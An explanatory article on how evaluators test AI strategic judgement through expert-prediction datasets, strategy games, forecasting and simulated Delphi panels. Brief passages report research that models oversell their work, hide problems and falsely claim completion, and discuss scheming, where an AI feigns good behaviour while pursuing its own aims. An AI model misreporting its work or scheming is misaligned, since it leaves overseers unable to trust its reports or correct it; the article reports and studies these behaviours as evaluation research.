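# Testing the strategic judgement of AI systems: predicting experts, playing strategy games and forecasting events

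## What is strategic judgement, and why is it hard to test?

Strategic judgement is the ability to choose well among courses of action when outcomes are uncertain, delayed or dependent on other people's choices. Generals, ministers, investors and company boards need it, and so do their advisers. Some of the advice they receive now comes from language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply. Developers also build agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them act as well as write.

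Researchers usually measure a model's abilities with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Benchmarks work well in mathematics and programming, where a proof checker or a set of software tests can check whether an answer is right. Nothing comparable exists for advice on whether to sign a treaty or build a factory. Evaluators therefore use proxy tests, which measure something they can score in place of the ability they care about. The usual proxies for strategic judgement are predicting what experts conclude, winning strategy games and forecasting events.

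### Judgement, knowledge, planning and execution

Suppose a Dutch maker of electric bicycles asks a language model for a two-page memo on whether to start selling in Poland, where one local manufacturer holds half the market. Part of the memo is knowledge, such as how many electric bicycles Poles buy, what the taxes are and who the dealers are. If the answer is yes, somebody must plan how to lease a warehouse, sign up dealers and ship stock before the spring season, and the firm must then carry out the plan. The rest is judgement, which includes deciding whether to enter Poland at all, picking the two or three facts out of fifty that should settle the matter, predicting how the local manufacturer will respond, choosing how much money to commit before learning more, and considering whether Poland was the right question in the first place.

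A person or an AI system can have one of these abilities without the others. A memo can report every sales figure correctly and still recommend a ruinous launch, and even a wise launch can fail because the bicycles don't arrive until November. People also confuse these abilities when they rate human strategists. In *6 potential misconceptions about AI intellectuals*, Ozzie Gooen, who builds software for decision analysis, estimates that most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy and owe their positions to many other skills. He gives no data for this figure, but if it is roughly right, a successful career is weak evidence of strategic judgement. This matters when an evaluator recruits successful people to mark a model's memo.

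*Can AI Do Strategy?* (2026), by the editors of the journal *Strategy Science*, treats strategy as choosing actions to bring about a desired future, and therefore as a matter of beliefs about cause and effect. It arranges strategic tasks on a "causal ladder" of four levels. The lowest is projecting a trend, such as how many bicycles Poles will buy in 2029 if sales keep growing as they have. The second is predicting the effect of a familiar action, such as a discount the firm has already tried at home. The third is extrapolating to actions the firm has never taken, such as entering a new regulatory regime. The fourth is building a new picture of how a business could work, as Sam Walton did with Walmart. Most of the Polish memo belongs on the third level, because it applies experience from the Netherlands to another country and somebody has to judge whether the analogy holds.

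### Three obstacles to marking the memo

A task is hard to verify when checking the output takes about as much work as doing the task again, or more. Sudoku is the opposite case, because checking a finished puzzle is much faster than solving it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei proposes a rule of thumb that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it. He considers verification easy when everyone agrees what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result of the check tracks quality closely, and graders can rank many solutions to one problem.

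The Polish memo does badly on every count, but for different reasons. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens, because the members of the second group have little in common. Some tasks are hard to verify only because checking them is expensive, and an evaluator with enough money can do it. Money alone would not be enough to verify the memo.

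To begin with, it has no answer key. Ground truth is an answer, established independently of the model and its graders, that an evaluator can score output against. Parts of the memo have ground truth. For example, an evaluator can use official statistics to check whether Poles bought as many electric bicycles last year as the memo claims. But the recommendation has none on the day the model writes it, so an evaluator might hire two retired executives to grade it. One likes bold moves and gives the memo 90 out of 100. The other remembers a failed launch in Hungary and gives it 40. The average, 65, measures how well the memo suits these two graders.

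They disagree partly about facts that nobody has yet and partly about what the firm should want, such as whether it should accept three years of losses for a position it might hold for twenty. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question conceptual when it has no accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of settling it, yet people can make progress on it by argument. Their clearest examples are philosophical, such as whether humans have free will, but they note that many practical subjects mix conceptual questions with ordinary ones. They think people can judge arguments more reliably than conclusions, and their dataset is based on that premise. For example, a grader who doesn't know whether the firm should enter Poland can still see that a memo is weak if it never considers that the local manufacturer might cut its prices.

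An evaluator who distrusts opinion could wait for the result. If the firm enters Poland, a fair verdict needs perhaps five years of accounts. By then the model that wrote the memo will have been replaced several times, so the grade would describe a system that nobody uses. If the memo advised staying out and the firm complied, there is no result to judge; the *Strategy Science* editors make the same point about strategies that a firm never pursues. Gooen suggests a way to avoid the wait. People would agree now that a highly trusted AI evaluator will grade the recommendation in ten years, and forecasters would predict that grade today. This gives a score immediately, but its reliability depends on the forecasters and the future grader.

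Even when the result of a decision is known, it is weak evidence of good judgement, because luck also affects it. Suppose that entry had a 60 per cent chance of earning 30 million euros and a 40 per cent chance of losing 20 million. Its expected value was 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10 million euros, so a firm that could survive the loss was right to enter. If the firm then lost money, an evaluator who marked by results would fail a memo that had rightly recommended entry.

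Judging advisers on more decisions makes the comparison more reliable, but only slowly. If one adviser's recommended ventures succeed 60 per cent of the time and another's succeed 50 per cent of the time, the weaker adviser will still finish level or ahead about 41 per cent of the time when each advises on ten independent ventures. To tell them apart with the usual statistical safeguards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference), an evaluator needs nearly 400 ventures from each, which is more than the number of countries a bicycle maker could enter. These figures also assume that success depends only on the advice and chance, whereas a real launch also depends on the warehouse manager, the exchange rate and what the rival does next.

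### Why people want such tests now

Developers train models heavily on tasks that a program can mark. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy, asks how far the resulting gains will carry over to other work. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a partial answer in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (2026). He expects AI systems that work as researchers to far exceed humans where feedback comes quickly and roughly match them elsewhere, and he thinks this pattern is already visible. Ordinary benchmarks may not show the weaker performance on tasks without quick feedback. According to *Benchmarking Real Work* (2026), existing evaluations include too few "fuzzy" tasks, which have an unclear goal or a result that is hard to check.

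Models' weaknesses also include how they report their own work. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Greenblatt reports that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. A market-entry memo is one such task. A model that found no reliable figures on the Polish manufacturer's costs might write a confident paragraph about them anyway, and the board would have little chance of noticing.

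Gooen wants tests for a more hopeful reason. He argues that developers could use existing technology to build "AI intellectuals", software that does the analytical work of consultants, policy analysts and public commentators, and that few people are trying. To the objection that AI improves only at verifiable tasks, he replies that models have also become better at writing elegant and maintainable code, although no simple test can verify those qualities. He adds that human intellectuals are hard to verify too, and in his opinion set a low bar. He expects modest benefits, because many bad decisions come from conflicts of interest or stubbornness, which better advice would not fix. He supposes that a 20 per cent improvement in an organisation's grand strategy might raise its profits by half a per cent. Gooen presents these ideas as a collection of thoughts and leaves the hard data for later.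 One reader replied that without a way to test such a system, people may never gain enough confidence to use it.

The second half of the *Strategy Science* framework also concerns confidence. It is a "delegation ladder" that describes how much discretion an organisation gives to AI. On the lowest rung, AI gathers and summarises information, like an analyst. On the next, it recommends options within a frame that people have set. Higher up, it makes recurring decisions within fixed limits, such as changing prices when a rival does, and at the top it proposes or carries out major commitments, such as entering a market. How fast an organisation moves up the ladder depends on whether it can score decisions credibly and repeatedly, contain or reverse mistakes, define "good" without inviting the system to game the definition, and assign responsibility when something goes wrong.

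This leads the editors to their main claim, that AI will enter strategy where its performance is "most measurable", even if other strategic tasks call for deeper reasoning. They compare strategy to algorithmic trading, where decisions moved to machines rather quickly once the machines had a verified record of better results. On this account, the bicycle maker would let a model adjust its Dutch prices every day long before it let one decide about Poland. The claim is a prediction about AI's authority to make decisions more than its influence on them. Managers can still request memos about Poland from a model with no track record, and the editors say AI is already widely used as an analyst. A board may then formally make a decision that a memo from an untested model has largely shaped.

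In *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026), Greenblatt considers what a larger transfer of authority would take: deferring to AI systems on risks from AI itself. The systems would do virtually all the work of developing safer and more capable successors, deal with outside threats such as rival AI projects, and make the strategic decisions. He expects that avoiding such deference will become uncompetitive and eventually infeasible as AI improves, though he would much prefer to gain more time first.

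Greenblatt's case for testing rests on how hard it is to catch mistakes in this kind of work. Decisions such as when to advance an AI system's capabilities, and how much effort to spend on safety meanwhile, bring little or no feedback. In at least some of the relevant fields, he argues, qualified humans would also need years, or at least many months, to check a project that represents years of work. The systems therefore have to be competent, and apply their competence faithfully, where nobody will catch their errors in time. Anyone deciding whether to hand over to them needs evidence of that competence beforehand.

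Readers may doubt some of the argument's assumptions. Greenblatt assumes that separate work has dealt with scheming, in which an AI system feigns good behaviour while pursuing its own aims. A capable schemer could pass a test of judgement and then use that judgement against its owners. He also proposes the level of top human experts as a reasonable target, though experts on AI risk disagree profoundly about what to do. He answers that the judgement of any of several researchers who disagree would be good enough, because AI labour could pursue many approaches at once and experiments would resolve some of the disputes. He also allows for a partial handover, in which people keep making the strategic decisions for a time and accept slower progress. He expects the tests to help developers improve their systems, but not to provide high levels of assurance.

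In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it. Alignment research is the effort to make AI systems behave as their makers intend. In "number-go-up" domains, a clear metric either improves or does not. "Normal science" raises vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was worth doing, but data and formal proof constrain the answers, and experts have a good record of reaching agreement. In "conceptual research", people have no experiments or proofs to rely on, so they think, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, and he also includes developing overall strategies for AI safety.

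How hard an idea was to come up with doesn't affect whether Carlsmith counts it as conceptual research. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but he excludes it because physicists could test it with mathematics and experiment. The Polish memo is harder to classify. The venture's success can eventually be measured by its profits, and Carlsmith says long-run metrics can evaluate business strategy, though slowly and with scarce data. But on the day the board votes, the directors can only think and argue, so the memo is conceptual at the time when assessing it matters. Carlsmith leaves open whether conceptual work will be harder for AI than science. In 2025 he already judged frontier models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and arguments can be developed without waiting for laboratory experiments. He is concerned that people may be unable to tell good conceptual work from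 bad.

### The proxies

Gooen's essay names three tests that he considers strong ways of verifying strategic ability, and they correspond to the main families of proxy.

An expert-prediction test scores a model by how closely its answers match experts' judgements, ideally ones reached after discussion. For example, an evaluator could give the bicycle memo to ten people who have taken firms into new countries, let them discuss it for an afternoon, and ask the model to predict their verdict. The evaluator would have an answer key by evening, but it would record only the panel's opinion. Greenblatt calls closeness to a human answer a flawed proxy because the best answer may differ from the humans' best guess.

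Strategy games have rules, rivals and a winner. A model might play *Civilization*, Gooen's example, or a business simulation with a market to enter. It plays through a harness, the software that gives it information, tools and memory and carries out its choices. Simulated years pass in hours, and the evaluator can replay the same opening a hundred times to average out luck. But the game can't test how the model handles anything the designer left out, which in the Polish case might be a ministry abolishing the subsidy for electric bicycles.

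In a forecasting test, a model estimates the probability of events that will clearly either happen or not. One question might be whether the ministry will renew its subsidy by June, which may be an assumption in the memo. An evaluator can collect hundreds of such questions, wait for the outcomes and compute a Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and what happened. The model is scored against real events rather than a panel's opinions or a game designer's rules. But even if it correctly gives the subsidy a 70 per cent chance, the firm must still decide whether to enter and how much money to commit.

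### What a score can support

Validity is the degree to which a score supports the conclusion someone draws from it. The same score can be valid for one conclusion and nearly worthless for another. Suppose an evaluator marks memos on whether a company should enter a new market, using a checklist that requires a sourced figure for market size, a section on risks and a clear recommendation. An average of 95 out of 100 is good evidence that a model writes complete memos. But it gives a board little reason to follow the model's advice to enter Poland, because the checklist doesn't test whether that advice is sound.

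Psychologists faced this problem when they set out to measure things like personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies their vocabulary to language models. A test has face validity if it looks like a test of the right thing, as a memo-writing exercise does. It has content validity if its tasks represent every important aspect of the ability. A set of memos in which entering the market is always the right answer would lack content validity, because a model could score full marks by recommending entry every time. Criterion validity is the most persuasive kind, because it links scores to an independent measure of the ability. For market entry, that measure would be a long record of good and bad recommendations, but compiling one raises the same problems of delay, luck and a missing answer key.

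Evaluators therefore depend on indirect evidence. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as a construct, a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, as one can measure height. Different tests of the same construct should agree with one another (convergent validity), and they should agree more with one another than with tests of unrelated things (discriminant validity). If scores on two mathematics benchmarks correlate no more strongly with each other than with scores on a geography or history quiz, they give little evidence of mathematical ability in particular, and may both reflect a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

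Strategic judgement needs the same comparison, because a newer model often improves on many tests at once. Rising scores in expert prediction, games and forecasting could all come from broader knowledge or more careful reading of instructions. There would be evidence for a distinct ability if a model's rank in forecasting predicted its rank in *Civilization* better than its rank in a geography quiz did.

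## Can a model predict what experts will conclude?

An expert-prediction test uses the experts' judgements as its answer key, so its results depend heavily on who the experts are and how the evaluator collects their views.

### How to build one

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether a model can assess advice about entering foreign markets. She collects thirty memos like the Polish one and writes several objections to each. For the Polish memo, she might object that the local manufacturer will cut its prices, or that the sales figures are five years old. She then asks six people who have taken firms abroad to rate how much damage each objection does, on a scale from 0 to 1. They work alone at first so that they don't influence each other. Where their ratings differ widely, they meet, explain their reasons and revise any rating they no longer believe. The evaluator keeps the final ratings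 secret, gives the model the same memos, objections and instructions, and compares its ratings with the experts'.

The secrecy guards against leakage, where a model has access to the answers it is supposed to predict, through its training data or a search engine. An evaluator can also avoid leakage by assembling the panel after the model's training ends.

The wording of the request also matters, because asking how damaging an objection is differs from asking how damaging the panel will find it. A model should answer the two questions differently if it predicts that the panel will be wrong. In most of the tests described here, the evaluator asks for the model's own view but scores it by its distance from the panel's, so a model loses points when it is right and the experts are wrong. Giving it credit in those cases requires a different kind of test.

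Ratings that experts revise after discussion make a better target than their first ratings, which contain mistakes as well as opinions. An expert may misread a memo, overlook the paragraph that answers an objection, or mark in a hurry. No model can predict such mistakes, so they only add noise to its score. Discussion removes many of them, and any remaining disagreement is more likely to be about the subject itself. But people also change their minds to please a senior colleague or to end a meeting, so the evaluator needs to collect independent ratings first and should keep them for comparison.

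### Rating arguments about conceptual questions

Cooper and colleagues built a test of this kind for conceptual questions. The version they described in September 2025 contains 442 position texts, each defending a view, and 951 critiques of those texts. The subjects include AI safety, decision theory, ethics, the philosophy of mind and politics. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, a post announcing an early release, also counts forecasts of far-future events as conceptual questions, which brings the category closer to strategy. The positions come from sources including books, blogs, magazines and philosophy coursework. Language models wrote about half of the critiques. To make the set hard for models, the researchers chose some critiques on which their best AI judges disagreed.

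A human expert reads a position and a critique and gives seven scores between 0 and 1:

- centrality, or how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false
- strength, or how far the critique refutes those claims
- correctness, or what proportion of the critique is true
- clarity, or whether a careful reader can pin down what it argues
- dead weight, or how much of it contributes nothing to the argument
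- single issue, or whether it keeps to one objection
- overall quality.

A detailed rubric defines these numbers. Suppose a position offers two independent grounds for its conclusion, each 50 per cent likely to hold and each sufficient alone. The conclusion is then 75 per cent likely. Completely refuting one ground would lower this to 50 per cent, a loss of one third, so a critique of that ground has a centrality of about a third. Centrality multiplied by strength measures how much of the position the critique refutes. Appeals to authority add nothing to strength, so "Most consultants would avoid Poland" would score zero unless the critic also explained why they would.

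Raters often disagree about whether a fault in a critique should lower its score for centrality or for strength. For example, a critic might say that the Polish memo has no plan for selling the business later, and that such a plan is essential. If the plan is unimportant, one rater may call this a weak attack on something central, and another a successful attack on something peripheral. Centrality multiplied by strength is low in both cases, so Cooper and colleagues use only this product when they score models.

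They rate arguments because few large philosophical debates have ended in agreement, but people on both sides often accept that a particular argument matters. Their example is a debate about utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good. One objection is that the theory conflicts with common intuitions about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save several, and another is that it breaks down when the amounts of good are infinite. People who will never agree about utilitarianism can still agree that the second objection is nearly irrelevant if the theory's defender has restricted it to finite cases. The example also shows why raters need context. An objection to the Polish memo that would be serious on its own is much weaker if the memo has already answered it on page two.

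One item in the dataset shows how a model can go wrong. Many philosophers hold that no conclusion about what people ought to do follows from premises that only state facts. The position text offers an apparent counterexample: one of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of her beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports that Aunt Dahlia holds a moral belief, and anyone can report that without taking a moral position. The second premise introduces the moral commitment, because calling all her beliefs true endorses her moral beliefs too. Three experts gave the first critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. Another critique, which located the fault in the second premise, received 0.95, 1 and 1.

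Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken critique 0.9. It correctly wrote that the first premise describes what somebody believes, but then wrote that the premise "smuggles in" moral content. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They found that putting worked examples in the prompt got models to reason more thoroughly, which prevented some of these errors but not all.

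### Turning ratings into a score

Scoring a model by the average squared difference between its ratings and the experts' rewards hedging. Suppose the experts gave only 0s and 1s, and a model picked the right side 80 per cent of the time. If it always answered 0 or 1, its mean squared error would be 0.20. If it answered 0.17 or 0.83 instead, the error would fall to about 0.16, although the model would be no better at telling good critiques from bad ones. A model could even score fairly well without understanding the critiques at all, by giving each one the dataset's average rating, a little over 0.3. Only a few frontier models beat that strategy in 2025.

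Cooper and colleagues therefore use a measure that depends on order, the weighted pairwise ranking error. It compares two critiques of the same position, *i* and *j*, to which the expert gave overall scores *h*ᵢ and *h*ⱼ, with *h*ᵢ the higher. If the model also scores *i* higher, the loss is zero. If it scores *j* higher, the loss is *h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ, and if it ties them, half of that. (The formula printed for ties subtracts the model's scores by mistake, which would always give zero, but the numerical example beside it halves the difference between the expert's scores.) The final figure averages the loss over all pairs of critiques of a position, and then over positions.

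Suppose an expert scores three objections to the Polish memo 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and a model scores them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2. The model puts the first two in the wrong order, which adds the difference between the expert's scores, 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, to the total. It orders the other two pairs correctly, so they add nothing. The loss is the average over the three pairs, 0.4/3, or about 0.13. Random ordering would add half of each difference on average, for a loss of (0.4 + 0.8 + 0.4)/6, or about 0.27. With this weighting, reversing two objections that the expert scored 0.45 and 0.43 adds very little to the loss, which is reasonable because an expert might reverse those two scores on another day.

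This measure doesn't account for whether a model is too harsh or too generous overall, and it can't use positions that have only one critique. The second measure, which the researchers call the custom weighted loss, has neither limitation. It adds half the absolute difference between the model's and the expert's overall scores to a weighted sum of the differences on the components. The weights are 0.2 for the product of centrality and strength, 0.1 each for correctness and clarity, and 0.05 each for dead weight and single issue. If the expert found the critique too unclear to follow, only clarity and the overall score count. On the Aunt Dahlia critique, Claude Opus 4 differed from the main rater by 0.9 on the overall score, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness. Its loss was 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10 = 0.73, about three times its average of 0.242 across the dataset.

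### How closely the experts agree

If experts disagree with one another, a model can't match them all. The level of agreement among raters therefore limits how high a model can score, and a score is hard to interpret without knowing that limit.

Emery Cooper rated nearly every critique in the dataset, and three colleagues each rated more than a hundred of the same critiques. Their ratings provide a baseline for how well another careful human reproduces Cooper's first ratings, which can be compared with GPT-5's performance on those critiques. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model in autumn 2025 and the best performer in this evaluation. The figures are custom weighted losses, so lower is better.

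| Second rater | Critiques in common | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5 was between 0.045 and 0.07 further from Cooper than each colleague was. The colleagues were themselves far from perfect agreement, so a loss of zero was not a realistic target.

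The researchers also tested how well ratings before discussion predict ratings after it. Four people independently rated 52 critiques, and two more rated part of the set. They then discussed their differences in seven or eight hours of meetings and some further writing. Their instructions were to revise only for reasons that concerned the critique, never merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by between 0.081 and 0.127 on average. Afterwards, they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069. GPT-5's ratings differed by 0.169, so they predicted the final average less accurately than any member's initial ratings did. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the final average includes their own revised ratings.

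Much of the improvement didn't require a discussion. Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, and 0.077 from it after she rechecked most of them without seeing her colleagues' ratings. She could consult the best AI judges while rechecking, but felt that they helped little compared with taking a second look. An evaluator on a small budget might therefore do better to have experts recheck their own work than to organise meetings. At the pace of this exercise, discussing a thousand critiques would take around 150 hours of everyone's time.

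Most large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or had different standards for how much detail a refutation needs. Disagreements about correctness often arose because raters had misestimated how many of a critique's claims were true, and these were easy to settle. Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the position that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only active interference by others can do that. The critique compared a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth, and suggested that both are equally unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique an overall score of 0.35, while three colleagues gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. The raters differed in how convincing they found the comparison, and further discussion didn't change that.

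Raters also had a lasting disagreement about when an objection in a critique counts as new. The position text called for the state to relocate households to mix ethnic groups, and the critique objected that people have a right to choose where they live. Scores ran from 0.13 to 0.70, partly because raters made different assumptions about whether the position's author had already considered such an obvious objection. A board reading that "the rival may cut its prices" would likewise be unsure whether the memo's forecast already allowed for a price cut.

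The exercise gives some support to the idea of rating arguments. Raters who disagreed about whether one critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But all six raters worked on the project or helped with it, and people in one research circle may share standards that others would reject. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. Cooper supplied most of the ratings, so a model's score on the full dataset mostly measures how closely it agrees with Cooper.

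The scores may also overstate models' ability for two reasons. First, the researchers' own long critiques are almost always strong, and model-written ones are disproportionately weak, so a model could do well by recognising a critique's style without following its argument. Second, Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest AI judges. This is a sensible way to find mistakes, but it finds only those that made her disagree with the models, so correcting them tends to move the answer key towards the models' ratings. The comparisons with her colleagues avoid this problem by using her first ratings.

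### What models have scored

Cooper and colleagues ranked about forty models by their loss, a weighted pairwise ranking error measured against Cooper's ratings on 856 pairs of critiques. GPT-5 had the lowest loss at 0.080, followed by OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090. The margins of error were about 0.02, so the order of these three is uncertain. Random ratings had a loss of 0.173, a little over twice GPT-5's, and a few of the smallest models did no better than that.

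Newer and larger models from the same company usually did better, and the overall ranking resembled that of general leaderboards. The researchers had thought the ranking might be stranger, because developers train chatbots to please their users, which could have made newer models worse at faulting an argument. The pattern they found makes it less likely that the scores are noise, but it is still unclear whether the test measures a distinct ability or general competence.

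Many recent models can write out extended reasoning, often called thinking, before they answer, but this didn't reliably help. In ten comparisons between a model with thinking and the same or a closely related model without it, thinking lowered the loss in six, raised it in three and made no difference in one. Claude Opus 4.1's loss fell from 0.090 to 0.086, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112. All the differences were small compared with the margins of error. Developers have trained models to think mostly on mathematics and programming, and Cooper and colleagues guess that training on problems with checkable answers doesn't carry over to conceptual ones.

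*ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 46 tasks that involve arguments, reports a result that fits this guess. When the researchers told a small model, DeepSeek-R1-7b, to think step by step, its score rose from 0.329 to 0.422 for assessing the perspective of arguments and from 0.306 to 0.373 for finding arguments in text, but only from 0.383 to 0.389 for judging the quality of arguments. A result from one small model can't settle the matter. Reasoning may still help here, since GPT-5 and o3-pro are themselves reasoning models, and better prompts did prevent some failures.

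The dataset has since grown and is now called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). It contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combines it with two other tests. One checks whether a model's stated beliefs and preferences are consistent, for instance whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The other has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which somebody can predict the model's choice or the model is dealing with copies of itself. LMCA makes up 60 per cent of the index and the other two tests 20 per cent each.

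According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, LMCA now scores a model by the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. These scores can't be compared directly with the losses reported in 2025. The researchers estimate from agreement between raters that a model with perfect judgement would score only about 85, because the human ratings contain errors. The other two tests have ceilings of about 100, so the ceiling for the whole index is about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.4 × 100).

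On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1. Scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024. The best models were close to the maximum score on the decision questions, where Claude Fable 5 got 98 per cent right, but well short of it on LMCA. From a loose extrapolation, Cooper and colleagues expect LMCA to start becoming less able to distinguish the best models around August 2027. They developed the index with Anthropic, whose model leads it, and outsiders can obtain LMCA only on request. Keeping the data private reduces leakage but makes the results harder to check.

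The 2026 results are slight evidence that the index measures something besides general competence. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's strongest model on many other benchmarks, yet it scored below Opus 5. Refusals don't explain this, because the researchers used Opus 5's answer wherever Fable 5 declined to answer, which if anything would have narrowed the gap. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and another company's Muse Spark 1.2 also led their companies' models on many outside tests but not on the index.

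LMCA can also test whether a model can write good arguments, since an adviser must write arguments as well as judge them. One model writes a new argument against a position, and a second model rates it after seeing three existing arguments and their human ratings. The researchers report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate, but they don't yet include the results in the index.

### Predicting a panel and simulating one

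Courts, committees that advise on new medicines and referees of scientific journals all reach verdicts on real questions at known times. An evaluator can record a model's prediction the day before a ruling and mark it the day after. But these verdicts depend partly on who sits on the panel and what its rules allow. A model might predict a court's rulings well by using information about the judges, just as an assistant who knows that the chairman hates debt can predict the board's vote on expanding into Poland without any idea whether the firm should expand. The verdict alone may also not show how divided the panel was. If a court splits five to four, one judge voting the other way would have reversed the answer that is marked as correct.

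Delphi panels suit an expert-prediction test better, because their organisers record individual judgements and encourage experts to revise them. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Each expert gives an estimate and explains it in writing. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the process repeats until their views settle. Anonymity keeps a senior member from dominating the group. A three-round study usually takes three to four months.

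Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, tested how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reaches the same conclusions as expert panels. They gave the model the original questions from six published expert consensus statements, on subjects such as insomnia, concussion and low back pain, and told it to use only public evidence available at the time of each study. The model reproduced 95 per cent of the experts' conclusions.

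That figure is hard to interpret. Some consensus statements of this kind were in textbooks and on medical websites long before Gemini 2.5 Pro finished training, and telling a model to ignore later sources can't remove what it has already learned. The 95 per cent may therefore include some recall. Judging the result also requires a simple baseline, such as the score from agreeing with every statement. A single facilitator reformatted the questions, prompted the model and compared its answers with the experts', which left room for unintended help.

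A second phase reduced the risk of recall. Six newly recruited clinicians answered 20 questions about chronic insomnia from one of the earlier studies, and the model answered them separately. The model's answers agreed in direction with the clinicians' 95 per cent of the time. This is a loose standard, because it would count as a match if the clinicians agreed slightly with a statement and the model agreed strongly. Speed and Metwally also found that the model's reasons lacked the practical experience in the clinicians' reasons. In a later study of strength training, the model differed from six senior experts on four of 159 questions. All four called for judgement about circumstances that the published evidence didn't cover, so they may be the most informative questions for testing strategic judgement.

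In both phases the model gave one set of answers, whereas Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, had models simulate an entire panel. Five copies of one model each received a different persona, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer, and gave an estimate with reasons. Another copy, acting as facilitator, summarised the answers, and the five then revised theirs. A simulated panel produces its own estimate, which may be useful even if it doesn't predict what particular people would say. Lorenz and Fritz also tested it as a predictor of experts by comparing its estimates with those of human panels in three published studies.

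The first used a study in which Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts how likely an attacker would be to succeed in developing malware with the help of a language model. The experts answered once for each of five security puzzles, assuming that the model could solve puzzles up to that difficulty. Two human panels differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. A panel simulated with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from one of them, Panel A, and a panel simulated with Claude Opus 4.1 was 12.8 points from it. The study was published after the training data of both models ended.

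GPT-5.1 was 5.0 points from Panel A, much closer than Panel B, which was 16.6 points from Panel A. GPT-5.1 must therefore have been at least 11.6 points from Panel B, so an evaluator who had recruited only Panel B would have reported a much worse result for the same answers. Nobody knows which panel was right, because both were estimating a probability in an imagined situation.

The largest gap between the models and the humans came on a puzzle called "Unbreakable". The models put the attacker's chances at 51 to 61 per cent, the humans at 30 to 39. Puzzles were ranked by how long the first human team took to solve them, and the experts in the original study had pointed out that this one took longer than its technical difficulty warranted. Lorenz and Fritz suggest this may explain the gap. If so, the models took a misleading solve time at face value, while the experts discounted it, as a board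 would want an adviser to do.

In the second study, Steve Barrett and colleagues asked for estimates of ten quantities connected with ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. The simulated panels came close to the human medians for probabilities, but less so for open-ended counts such as the number of attackers. They also misjudged the size of ransoms. According to the briefing, 30 per cent of victims pay, and those who do hand over 550,000 dollars. Most of the simulated experts multiplied the two figures and started from 165,000 dollars, although the question concerned only victims who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made this clear and ran the question again, GPT-5.1 came within 6 per cent of the human median. An advantage of simulation is that researchers can read the reasoning, find a misunderstanding and repeat the exercise cheaply. The second run is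 weaker evidence of predictive ability than the first, though, because the researchers already had the human answers when they reworded the question.

The third was a 2019 study of how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both simulated panels gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human median of 120. The study was published before the models' training ended, so they may have seen its results and still failed to reproduce them. For 2300, the two models' medians differed from each other by a factor of 2.6. Across all three studies, the simulated panels' answers were close to the human panels' near familiar baselines and diverged as the questions required longer extrapolation. Entering a new country also requires extrapolation, so a model's agreement with experts about the firm's home market would be weak evidence that it would agree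 with them about Poland.

None of these human estimates can be checked, so Lorenz and Fritz also ran simulated panels on a task with known answers. They hid how often one AI agent had succeeded on a set of security problems and asked a panel to estimate the figure from other agents' results. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 missed by between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points on average, while simply using the other agents' mean missed by 12 to 20 points. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the agents' names. The models were relying heavily on what they knew about particular AI systems, which is legitimate, but it means that a panel that is accurate in one field may be less accurate in another where it lacks such knowledge.

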